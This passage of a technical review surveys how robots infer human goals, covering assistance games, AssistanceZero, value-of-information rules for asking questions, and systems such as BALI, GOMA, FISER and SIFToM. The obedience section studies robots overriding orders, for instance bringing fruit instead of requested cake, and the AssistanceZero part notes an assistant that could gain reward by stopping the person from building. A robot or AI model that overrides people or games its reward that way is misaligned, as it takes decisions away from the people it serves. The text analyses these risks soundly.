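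The principal was also a program. It followed the best joint plan to its gem and switched to a plan of its own only when chance explained the robot's moves ten times better than cooperation did. The test therefore matched the robot's assumption that the principal plans for the team. The human judgments partly check this assumption, since people interpreted the scenes much as CLIPS did. But they were watching a scripted principal, and the experiment did not test whether people who need a key from a robot behave like that program.

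Researchers can no longer rerun the grid experiment exactly, because OpenAI shut down curie in January 2024. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect similar results from davinci-002, the model they used for the household problems. This seems likely, since the language model only had to match short sentences to short commands.

### Later versions

The comparison with language models has changed more. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models…*, tested newer models on 30 two-player gem mazes. GPT-4o's judgments of the goal correlated with people's at only 0.36, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 0.81. Their own system, LIRAS, reached 0.78. Two halves of the human group correlated at just 0.73 with each other, so the test cannot separate o3 from LIRAS. These mazes apparently included no spoken request, so the result doesn't show how o3 would do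 on the CLIPS problems. (Saad and colleagues did include requests in their later puzzles on the same kind of grid, and found GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 comparable to people when the prompt contained worked examples.)

LIRAS also removes some of the manual work by using a language model to translate a description of the game into rules in the planning language. A planner then infers the goal much as in CLIPS. When a key could open several doors, the correlation between LIRAS's inferences and people's was 0.75, while o3's fell to 0.52. When keys opened doors of a different colour, o3 did slightly better than LIRAS, at 0.79 against 0.74. So an explicit planner helps with some unusual rules but not all. The description must still include all the rules, even those people would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building.

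Other work relaxes the assumptions that the principal sees everything and that the robot hears her correctly. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) uses a one-player version of the gem puzzle with keys hidden in boxes, so an observer has to infer both which gem the player wants and what she believes about the boxes. *SIFToM* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the inferred goal and joint plan to interpret noisy or mispronounced speech. Its system came close to human accuracy on difficult spoken instructions in simulated homes, and the team also demonstrated it on a mobile robot preparing breakfast.

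*MIGU* (2026) combines an instruction with a pointing gesture to estimate which object or place the person means. It still assumes that the target is somewhere in the robot's picture of the scene, so, like a system that chooses from a list of goals, it can't identify one that is missing. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to infer goals quickly enough to help without being asked, using a planner during training to estimate how likely a person's actions are.

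*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a system that infers a person's goal without a fixed list of possible goals. For example, a person says something like "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts cooking. A language model suggests dishes that fit her words and actions so far, scores them, and adds or drops dishes as she continues. The robot then plans a few steps ahead to choose an action that suits the likely dishes.

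In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI caused an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps per session without asking any questions, compared with 11 to 13 for systems that used only words or only actions. But it named the right dish 57.5% of the time, barely more than the 56.7% of a system that used only dialogue. The drop in unnecessary steps may therefore owe more to looking ahead, which the language-only systems did not do, than to a better idea of the goal. BALI did have the right dish among its top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with at most 90% for the others. It was therefore usually choosing between a few plausible dishes. When the robot could ask the person about them, it named the right one 75% to 79% of the time.

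## Acting while the goal is uncertain: helping, asking or obeying

A robot that asks the cook a question is more likely to guess her dish correctly, but it also interrupts her. Whether it should ask depends on how unsure it is and how bad a mistake would be for her. She may also prefer a robot that does exactly what she says.

### A game in which only one player knows the goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the model that researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world, which starts in a randomly chosen state. A value θ (theta), also randomly chosen, describes what the person wants. Only the person sees θ, but both know how likely each value was. At every step, both see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, which depends on the state, their actions and θ. Both try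 to maximize the total reward.

Because the robot and the person share the same reward, both gain when she teaches it what she wants. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, each either a paperclip or a staple. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52. If she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each is worth only 1. A robot that watched her do this would infer only that θ is between 0.5 and 1, and would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

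Ordinary inverse planning assumes that a person acts only to reach her goal, so it doesn't account for this kind of teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a similar example from cooking, in which the person's best move is to wait one turn because any ingredient she picked up would probably mislead the robot.

### Why exact solutions are hard

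When two cooperating players each have private information, finding their best pair of strategies can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that it can be represented as a single POMDP, in which an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ instructs both players. To carry out its strategy from the best pair, the robot needs to track only the current state and its posterior over θ.

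The number of possible instructions is still enormous, because the coordinator doesn't know θ and has to tell the person what to do for each value it might have. With four gems and five possible moves, there are 5⁴ = 625 sets of instructions for her at every step, and with twenty gems there are about 95 trillion. The 2018 paper describes a faster exact method, but by its account that method is still far from handling the real world, which has many variables and continuous movement.

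The solution also assumes that the two players agreed on their strategies before she learned θ, but a person and a new robot have no such agreement. The robot then needs a model of her, because what an action reveals depends on what she would have done with a different goal, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out.

Even a nearly exact solution may be too hard to compute in general. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds. Their algorithms run in a reasonable time and approach at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best joint strategy would have earned. They prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. Learning is also slow. By their bound, halving the per-round shortfall from that 63% level takes about sixteen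 times as many rounds. These results describe the worst case, though, and helping in an ordinary kitchen may be much easier.

### Helping to build an unknown house

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, found an approximate solution to a much larger game. In a simplified version of Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

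A standard trial-and-error learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for the blocks it placed helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by preventing the person from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions for good moves, and the network learns to choose those moves directly. After training, the assistant did just as well without the search.

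A simulated person needed 245 block changes to build a house alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26% of the house. Assistants trained to imitate people reduced the person's block changes by only four or five. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate people and 4.0 for an expert human.

Training the assistant also required a realistic simulated person. Real people completed 25% of a house in three minutes, but one candidate model, which was roughly Boltzmann-rational, completed 79%. Laidlaw and colleagues instead chose a model that completed 26% by combining planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions.

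The assistant could not ask questions, but it could learn from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Learning from corrections works well in Minecraft, where a wrong block is easy to remove, but less well in a puzzle where each key disappears after one use.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the principal wants one of two gems, and the robot gives the likelier one a probability of 0.7. Using a key on the wrong door carries a penalty of 10. Asking her carries a penalty of 2 and reveals which gem she wants. If the robot acts on the likelier goal, its expected penalty is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it should ask. At a probability of 0.8, both options have an expected penalty of 2, and above that the robot should act without asking.

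Other features of the situation can change the answer:

| Situation | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier gem at 0.7, mistake costs 10 | 3 | 2 | Ask |
| Likelier gem at 0.9 | 1 | 2 | Act |
| Gem at 0.7, but she can correct a mistake at a cost of 4 | 1.2 | 2 | Act |
| Gem at 0.7, but the robot misunderstands one answer in ten | 3 | 3 | Either |
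| Gem at 0.7, but the same action suits both gems | 0 | 2 | Act |

As the last row shows, a robot that is uncertain about the goal gains nothing by asking if the answer would not change what it does. The value of information is the amount by which an answer would lower the expected loss from the robot's action, and a question is worth asking when that amount exceeds the loss from asking. In the first row, the answer would lower the expected loss by 3 and asking would add 2, so the robot should ask.

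### A shortcut that never asks

Working out the value of information takes extra computation. The expected-cost rule in CLIPS avoids this computation by assuming that the robot will know the true goal after its next step, whatever that step is.

Suppose the robot can also wait for a turn, at a penalty of 0.5. Under this rule, asking has an expected penalty of 2, because the robot will then know the goal and make no mistake. But the robot also calculates as if it will know the goal after waiting, so waiting has an expected penalty of only 0.5, and the robot waits. If it has learned nothing by the next turn, it makes the same calculation and waits again.

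Asking a question carries a penalty and is useful only for its answer. Under this rule, the robot plans as if it will learn the goal after any step, even without asking, so it never asks if a step with a smaller penalty leaves both goals within reach. If it had to choose between asking and opening a door at once, it would compare 2 with 3 and ask. The shortcut does little harm when the principal keeps moving, since her next steps may reveal the goal anyway, but it fails when she stands still and waits for the robot.

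To value a question correctly, the robot has to consider the possible answers and what it would do after each. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system that does this with language models. REVOIR lists a few things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then drafts several questions, simulates the answer a user with each intent would give, and estimates how good its best action would be afterwards. It asks the best question only if the expected benefit over acting immediately outweighs the user's effort. When users can correct it, REVOIR uses the same kind of simulation to estimate what it would learn by acting first.

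On household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' individual preferences. A model trained to ask questions on these tasks satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did better than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct mistakes, REVOIR often found no advantage in asking. However, a language model played the users, so the experiments don't measure how many questions real people would tolerate.

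Language models don't reliably make this judgment unaided. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that general reasoning models asked for less clarification when they put more effort into reasoning. In games where a listener must pick out an object, *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini asked more often when it was uncertain, while Qwen2.5-VL models' questions had little relation to their uncertainty. People's answers rarely improved the models' performance, partly because many of the questions were uninformative. The models in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) did better in one respect, since almost all their questions named the piece causing the confusion.

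### When BALI interrupts

Ghose and colleagues describe BALI, the cooking assistant, as asking only when the expected information outweighs the interruption. Its actual rule is cruder. BALI measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one dish is certain and highest when all candidates are equally likely. It asks when

entropy / log(number of candidate dishes) > cost of interrupting

The penalty for interrupting is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. BALI decides whether to interrupt without considering how much it could learn by asking. Once it has decided to interrupt, it picks the question whose answers should reduce the entropy most.

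With two dishes at 0.7 and 0.3, the ratio is 0.88. BALI asks the user if the ratio is higher than the penalty for interrupting, regardless of whether the wrong dish would be a small nuisance or would ruin dinner. The ratio also depends on how many unlikely dishes are on the list. Two dishes at 50% each give a ratio of 1. If the language model adds eight more with almost no probability, the ratio falls to 0.3, and BALI may not ask even though the first two dishes are still equally likely.

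The rule still worked well in simulation. BALI asked an average of 1.9 questions per session, and its last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through instead of 60%. Unnecessary steps fell from 4.9 to 4.1 or 3.1, depending on the language model.

Ghose and colleagues also tried BALI on a robot arm with three people. One of them asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables that suited several dishes. The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. She said the bowl, and the robot helped her make a salad. She marked one of its steps, pouring oil into the bowl, as a mistake. The robot took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, which could bother a cook more than its questions.

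### Deciding what to tell the person

As well as asking questions, the robot should share what it knows when the person needs it. If she opens the fridge to look for plates and the robot has seen them on the coffee table, it should tell her.

In *GOMA* (Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024), a robot chooses both questions and statements by how much they would change a plan. It tracks what it believes and what the person probably believes and wants. For each fact it could share, it compares the plan it expects her to follow now with the one she would follow if she knew the fact. For each fact she might know, it compares its own plans with and without that fact. It then subtracts a penalty for speaking and picks the most valuable message, or says nothing if no message's value exceeds the penalty.

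Ying and colleagues call this two-level reasoning, but it is first-order theory of mind ("she thinks the plates are in the fridge"), because the robot attributes to her a goal and beliefs about the physical world, but no beliefs about the robot's mind.

GOMA was tested in a cooking game where neither player could see the other's room. The score counted steps, messages and penalties for cold food, so lower was better. It averaged 58.1 with GOMA and 65.1 with a silent assistant. An assistant that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked about progress did worse than the silent one, averaging 72.0.

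In a simulated home, pairs that included GOMA finished 56% faster than a person working alone, although part of that gain comes from having a helper at all. A competing assistant that used a language model talked mostly about its own search and didn't mention objects the person needed. A third assistant shared random facts. In a study with 12 people, this helped no more than silence, because participants stopped paying attention. They rated GOMA highest on all four questions, including whether the assistant understood their goal.

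How much a plan changes is only a proxy for whether it improves. If two equally close cupboards hold plates, telling the person about one may reverse her route without saving her any effort. The robot could instead compare the effort the two plans take, but Ying and colleagues argue that a message's effect on the whole task is hard to estimate directly.

### Looking again

A robot can also reduce its uncertainty without speaking. In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) describe a robot that searches for an object using words, pointing and its camera. Each source gives a likelihood for every place the object might be, and the robot multiplies these likelihoods, using weights that set how much each source counts. It can move, look again or declare that it has found the object. Each move or look carries a small penalty, so the robot has to decide when more evidence is no longer worth gathering.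 Its planner simulates several steps ahead, so it can account for the value of another look.

The researchers ran the search in five simulated environments, with ten trials per condition:

| Instruction | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Words and pointing | 89% | 77 |
| Words only | 71% | 96 |
| Pointing only | 62% | 123 |
| None | 48% | 162 |
| Wrong pointing | 17% | 91 |
| Wrong words | 9% | 96 |
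| Conflicting words and pointing | 2% | 59 |

Words and pointing complement each other, but a wrong cue is much worse than no cue. When the words and pointing conflicted, the robot stopped soonest and almost never found the right object. A person would probably ask "Which one?", but the robot's available actions don't include asking a question.

Conflicts like this could easily arise in practice. The paper's best method for estimating where someone is pointing was off by an average of 14 degrees on a set of real images. At two metres, that is an error of about half a metre, enough to pick out the wrong mug. The team also ran the full system on a four-legged robot, but only as a demonstration.

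### Should a robot do what it is told?

All of these systems treat an instruction as evidence of what the person wants, whereas a simpler robot would just carry it out. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares the two approaches. In each round, a person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The person knows what she wants but doesn't always order the action that serves it best. An obedient robot carries out her mistaken orders too, while a robot that infers her preferences from all her orders can avoid some of those mistakes.

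Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot that infers what a person wants from her orders never does worse on average than one that always obeys, provided it has a correct model of her. It does better unless she always gives the best order. To do better, it must sometimes disobey, because a robot that always obeys can do only as well as her orders. In the long run, it obeys her only when she gives the best order. The more mistakes she makes, the more it eventually gains, but the longer it takes to learn from her.

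The argument can fail if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a person always wants coffee in the morning but says "tea" by mistake one day in five. An obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time, while a robot that follows the majority of five orders is right 94% of the time. Now suppose instead that she never misspeaks, and that she wants tea whenever she has slept badly, which is also one day in five. Her orders look the same, but the obedient robot is now right every day, and the other robot brings coffee on the days she wants tea. If its model doesn't include how she slept, it will treat her orders for tea as mistakes, and seeing more mornings will make it more confident that they are.

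In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models left out some of the features the person cared about could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the always-obedient robots. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

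The paper also proposes a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys while inferring her preferences from each order alone and checking whether the action it would choose under those preferences matches the one she ordered. Almost any single order is the best choice under some set of preferences, so if the model is adequate, the two should nearly always match. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying. In simulation, this check helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others. But it would not catch the tea problem, because an order for tea on any single morning fits a simple preference for tea.

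Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The mathematics supports letting robots decide only when they have good models of people, and the paper includes no data from people.

### Assuming the wrong depth

A robot's model can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that tries to learn whether people may walk on the grass by watching someone cross a park. If she is just walking, she takes the grass half the time when it is allowed and never when it is not. If she is teaching, she always takes the grass when it is allowed, to make the rule clear.

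Suppose she takes the pavement. With equal priors, a robot that doesn't expect her to be teaching assigns a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, to the grass being allowed, while a robot that does expect it assigns zero. If she was just walking, the second robot's certainty is unjustified. In level-k terms, it has assumed that she reasons one level deeper than she does.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) and related work had favoured robots that expect teaching. Milli and Dragan proved that this expectation is riskier in one sense. A robot that expects teaching but meets a person who isn't teaching never does better than a robot that expects no teaching but meets a teacher. The robot that expects no teaching already responds as well as possible to a person who isn't teaching, so the other robot can't do better with that person. A teacher can only improve the first robot's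 results.

A designer, however, can choose only the robot, not the person. These invented scores obey the theorem:

| | She teaches | She does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot expects teaching | 10 | 3 |
| Robot expects no teaching | 5 | 4 |

If half of all people teach, the robot that expects teaching averages 6.5 and the robot that expects no teaching averages 4.5. The theorem guarantees that expecting no teaching gives the better worst case, here 4 instead of 3. Which assumption is better on average depends on how often people teach.

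Milli and Dragan tested this on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile, each either safe or costly. Some were paid only for their own moves, while others also earned a bonus based on the score of a learner who would watch them. The robot that expected teaching did badly with people who had no learner, as the theorem suggests. It also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach, but that difference was not statistically significant.

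The robot that expected teaching did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. Real teachers were less consistent, and the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the model without teaching did. This mix of teachers does not fully explain the result, because when Milli and Dragan simulated it, the robot that expected teaching still guessed correctly 90% of the time and stayed ahead. Real people must have departed from the model in other ways, which they did not identify.

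This seems to conflict with the advice that a robot should be a pragmatic listener, since such a listener also assumes that the person chooses her signals with a listener in mind. But most speakers in the word games did choose the more informative word. Because people usually speak to be understood and walk to get somewhere, a robot might reasonably expect a person's words to be more informative than her route.

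### The case for doing exactly what she said

In the obedience model, a robot's score depends only on how well the outcome serves the person's preferences. The best arguments for following instructions literally concern things this score leaves out.

One advantage of literal obedience is predictability. If the principal knows that the robot fetches only what she names, she can ask for both keys and get both. A robot that infers her goal also acts on its prior, its estimate of how reliable she is and its record of her past requests, none of which she can see. If it brings the yellow key unasked twice and then leaves it behind, she has to work out why before she can rely on the robot again. Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that simpler robots may do better if people find them easier to teach.

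Responsibility is also easier to assign when a robot obeys orders. If it unlocks a door on a user's order and something goes wrong, the order shows who made the decision. If it unlocks the door because it estimated an 83% chance that the user wanted it unlocked, the responsibility could lie with the user, the designer who chose the prior, or whoever supplied the data.

A person may also have a right to decide, even when she decides badly. Suppose someone on a diet orders cake, and the robot correctly infers that she will regret it and brings fruit. The obedience model would count this as a gain for the robot, but many people would still object because the choice was hers. A designer could include her wish to be obeyed among her preferences, but the robot would then have to estimate how strong that wish is. If the designer leaves it out, the robot's model of her preferences is missing a feature,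 which is the kind of error that makes disobedience backfire.

These are strong reasons not to override an order, but much weaker reasons not to add to one. A robot that brings both the red key she asked for and a yellow one has not disobeyed her. The obedience model can't represent this distinction because each order in it specifies a complete action. Strict compliance can also be dangerous. Milli and colleagues mention a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control, which the car should not allow.

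Their robot can obey or disobey but cannot speak. Suppose a robot can also ask, and is 90% sure that an order is a slip. The loss is 10 for carrying out a slip, 30 for overriding an order the person meant, and 2 for asking. Obeying then has an expected loss of 9 and overriding an expected loss of 3, so the robot should ask. With these losses, asking is best whenever the probability of a slip is between 20% and about 93%, and asking leaves the decision with the person.

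## Robots that use language models to infer intent

A robot needs some idea of what a person might mean before it can decide whether to ask a question. In CLIPS, that idea came mostly from a planner, and a language model only checked whether the person's words fitted a command. Newer systems rely more on the language model and differ in where they infer what the person wants.

One design has an explicit inference step, in which the system names the task the person wants done before planning how to do it. Another keeps a probabilistic model of the person, as CLIPS does, and uses a language model to supply some of the probabilities. A third design, used in vision-language-action models, turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements, so any inference about the person is hidden inside a neural network.

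Some indirect requests require no inference about the person. SayCan, a 2022 system, uses a language model to score how likely each subtask available to the robot is to help with an instruction. According to *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), SayCan's most ambiguous request came from someone who had spilled a coke and wanted something to clean it up with. The only cleaning tool around was a sponge, so the robot needed information about what sponges are for but none about the speaker.

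In their own, harder example, a woman tidying a room says, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" General knowledge about sofas doesn't help, but if the robot has watched her put several books into a box, it can guess that she wants the book still on the sofa.

### Naming the task before planning

Wan and colleagues built FISER (Follow Instructions with Social and Embodied Reasoning) for requests like this. They assume the woman has an overall goal, such as tidying the bedroom, made up of subgoals, such as having every book in the box. She works through the subgoals, chooses one she wants help with, decides on a task for the robot, and puts it into words. The robot observes only the room, her actions so far, and her words.

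FISER works backwards from these to predict the task, down to the particular book, in a step that Wan and colleagues call social reasoning. The next step, embodied reasoning, plans the actions for that task. An optional step before both predicts the subgoal as a four-part phrase such as "for all, book, inside, box".

The main version is a small neural network of 4.7 million parameters, with one module for each step. The planning module receives the predicted task instead of the woman's words, so it can't check the task against her request. If the first module predicts the wrong book, the robot will fetch that book.

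Wan and colleagues tested FISER on HandMeThat, a benchmark they describe as a household rendered in text. A simulated person does part of a job, stops, and makes one request. The requests come in four levels:

- At level 1, the request is unambiguous and the robot only has to plan.
- At level 2, the robot can find the right object by working out the person's goal from her earlier actions.
- At level 3, it must also consider why she chose those words. Suppose there are books all over the room but only one coat, both the coat and a book are on the sofa, and either would help her. If she wanted the coat she could just ask for it, so "that from the sofa" probably means the book. This is the same inference as "blue" for the blue mug.
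- At level 4, several objects fit everything the robot knows. She needs one more piece of fruit for a picnic, for example, and the fridge holds several kinds.

The robot had one attempt of four or five steps, because with more time it could have succeeded by trying every object. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. The averages weight the levels equally.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
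|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with hints about the benchmark | 82 | 25 | 13 | 9 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo with hints and FISER's steps | 80 | 36 | 18 | 17 | 37.8 |
| Small network trained only on actions | 77.7 | 55.3 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 51.9 |
| Small network trained on tasks and actions together | 74.3 | 73.7 | 47.3 | 41.3 | 59.2 |
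| Small network with separate modules (FISER) | 89.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| FISER with the subgoal step | 72.0 | 74.0 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 62.3 |

### Why FISER did better

Wan and colleagues conclude that inferring the task explicitly works better than predicting actions directly. The full FISER network beat the network trained only on actions at every level, by 19 points at level 2. But the full network was trained on the correct task for each request as well as the correct actions, and this extra information may have helped regardless of the two-step design.

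The network trained on tasks and actions together helps distinguish these explanations, because it received the same extra information but had no separate modules. At level 2 it scored almost the same as the version with separate modules, so nearly all of the gain there came from learning the tasks. Separating the modules mattered most at level 1, where it raised the score from 74.3% to 89%. Requests at that level are unambiguous, so the separation seems to have helped mainly with planning.

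The subgoal step raised success at level 4 from 42.7% to 51% but lowered it at level 1 from 89% to 72%. A robot can apparently do worse on a plain request if it has to guess the person's wider plan first. Wan and colleagues suggest that predicting the plan takes up capacity that the small network needs for acting.

GPT-4 Turbo provides a cleaner comparison because it had no training on the benchmark. Compared with hints alone, asking it to name the task before acting raised its success at all three ambiguous levels and lowered it slightly at level 1. Wan and colleagues describe the improvement as significant at every level, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4 Turbo without hints. The gains over hints alone are also modest. The scores are whole percentages, which suggests that each rests on about 100 episodes. If so, the rise from 13% to 18% at level 3 could be due to chance, although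 success also rose at the other two ambiguous levels.

### What the small network learned

A network with fewer than five million parameters had an average score about 70% higher than GPT-4 Turbo's. Wan and colleagues take this as evidence that pretraining and careful prompts are not enough for this kind of reasoning. The small network may instead have learned patterns specific to this benchmark.

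Some of GPT-4 Turbo's errors support the alternative. When the simulated person was preparing soup, GPT-4 Turbo offered her a radish because some soups contain radishes. The benchmark counted this as a wrong guess about her intention because none of its goals involved putting radishes in soup, but the guess would have been reasonable in a real kitchen.

The scores at levels 3 and 4 support the same conclusion. FISER did better than people at both, and at level 4 the available information doesn't determine the answer, so the network could beat people there only by having learned which answers tend to be correct in the benchmark. Wan and colleagues describe this as learning a strong prior over what humans are likely to want. That prior is accurate for the simulated human, but a household robot would have to learn the equivalent from the people it lives with, who make far fewer requests than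 a training set contains.

GPT-4 Turbo also made errors unrelated to the benchmark's conventions. It handed over objects that were already where they belonged, including some the person had just put there. It failed at planning in about a fifth of the level 2 tasks that Wan and colleagues examined, for example by going to the wrong place for an object. When they removed every object irrelevant to the person's goal from the description, it still succeeded less than 85% of the time, and its success rate fell sharply as they put those objects back. Much of the difficulty was therefore in picking out the few relevant objects from a long list.

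Explicit inference does not guarantee good results either. On an earlier version of HandMeThat, Wan and colleagues compared FISER with a system by Cao and colleagues that repeatedly infers the goal in symbolic form, using hand-written structures. That system completed 25% of the level 2 tasks and FISER completed 63%.

### Describing the scene instead of reasoning about it

FISER assumes that a robot can resolve an ambiguous request by reasoning about what it already knows. An alternative is to give the language model a richer description of the scene and let it infer what the person wants. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on HandMeThat.

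The CEMIR (Context-Enriched Multimodal Intent Recognition) system adds descriptions and pictures to the record of a person's actions but doesn't change the person's request. For each action, one language model writes a short description of the scene, and an image generator turns it into a picture. The model being tested then receives the original text, the descriptions and the pictures, but not FISER's instruction to work out the intention first.

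The pictures contain no new observations, because the generator works only from the text. They could still help by making relevant details more prominent. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generated images slightly improved models' answers to text questions. Two people checked the generated material for 498 actions and found that 94% of it agreed with the facts of the episode.

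Hosseynzadeh and colleagues ran both methods on 400 episodes, 100 at each level, with four language models and three attempts per episode. For FISER, they used only its prompts and didn't train a network. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the strongest and weakest models found the right object.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with FISER | 81.3 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
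| GPT-5 with CEMIR | 83.0 | 18.3 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with FISER | 21.7 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B with CEMIR | 20.0 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

None of the 16 comparisons (four models at four levels) showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The same was true when the researchers gave the smallest model only the descriptions or only the pictures. Pictures alone raised its level 2 score from 6% to 13.3%, but with eight such tests, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

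This is fairly good evidence that neither method is much better than the other overall. For GPT-5, the confidence interval for the difference across all levels runs from 1.25 points in FISER's favour to 2.25 in CEMIR's. The intervals are wider at individual levels. At level 2, the true difference for GPT-5 could be about 5 points in either direction, which is large compared with a score of 18%. CEMIR also needs two additional models to produce its descriptions and pictures, which is a reason to prefer FISER if the two perform equally well.

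The experiment can't show whether either method helps, because no group of models received the plain text with neither FISER's steps nor CEMIR's additions. Hosseynzadeh and colleagues rely on the earlier results of Wan and colleagues for the claim that structured reasoning closes most of the gap. Those results came from GPT-4 Turbo and from trained networks. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers without being told to, so FISER's prompts may add little to what it already does. (The percentages in the two studies are not comparable, since the episodes, worked examples and rules for scoring all differed.)

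A stronger model helped most with plain requests (level 1). From the smallest model to GPT-5, success with FISER rose by 60 points at level 1 but by only 12, 4 and 4 points at the other three levels. In this test, stronger models improved far more at planning than at inferring intent, though newer models may do better.

### Using the goal to hear the request

Sometimes the robot doesn't know what the person said. If a fan is running while someone asks for the tomato, the robot may hear "potato". SIFToM, a system by Ying and colleagues for interpreting unclear speech, uses the person's actions to infer what they probably asked for. It uses the second design, which combines a probabilistic model of the person with a language model that supplies one part of the calculation.

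SIFToM starts with speech-recognition software, which turns the sound into a transcript. The language model Llama-3.1-70B then translates the transcript into a task for the robot and gives that task a probability. If the task is possible and its probability is high enough, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, SIFToM looks at what the person has been doing. It uses inverse planning to find the joint goals that best explain her actions, and for each one it lists the tasks she might have left to the robot. It scores each task by

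P(*r* | *a*, *t*) ∝ P(*r* | *t*) × Σ P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*, *r*)

Here *r* is the robot's task, *h* is the person's own part of the joint goal, *a* is her actions so far and *t* is the transcript. The sum runs over the parts she might be doing herself. The language model supplies P(*r* | *t*), and the inverse planner supplies the rest. The robot carries out the task with the highest score.

In a demonstration, a person put a bowl and some milk on a table and asked for the cereal, but background noise turned the request into "Can you pass the CD box?" There was no CD, so SIFToM used her actions, which suggested cereal and possibly coffee. As an invented example, suppose her actions give cereal a probability of 0.7 and coffee 0.3, and the language model gives them 0.04 and 0.01 from the transcript, because "CD" sounds more like "cereal" than "coffee". Multiplying these gives 0.028 and 0.003,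 which normalize to a probability of about 0.9 for cereal. Systems that only translated the transcript tried to get a CD, even though they had a list of possible goal objects.

CLIPS uses the language model to estimate how likely the words are if the person had a certain command in mind. SIFToM's formula instead uses the probability of the task given the words, which already includes the language model's estimate of which tasks people usually request. This difference could matter because, if the model rates milk as a common request, milk gets extra weight even when neither the sound nor her actions favour it.

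SIFToM may also fail when the person asks for a tomato. It uses her actions to interpret the request only when the transcript leads to an impossible or doubtful task, which saves time on clear requests but leaves plausible mishearings uncorrected. If the software transcribes "tomato" as "potato" and there is a potato on the counter, the language model will probably assign high confidence to that request, and the robot will fetch the potato without checking whether it fits the salad she is making.

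### How much the inference helped

To test SIFToM, Ying and colleagues recorded five people giving 280 spoken instructions for household tasks in a simulator. They then added noise, foreign accents or mispronounced words to make 3,080 recordings, including the originals. They also filmed 36 videos of a person preparing breakfast and asking a robot for help, again with background noise. In both tests, the systems had to identify the task the person wanted done.

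| | Right task, simulated homes | Speedup, simulated homes | Right task, breakfast videos |
|---|---|---|---|
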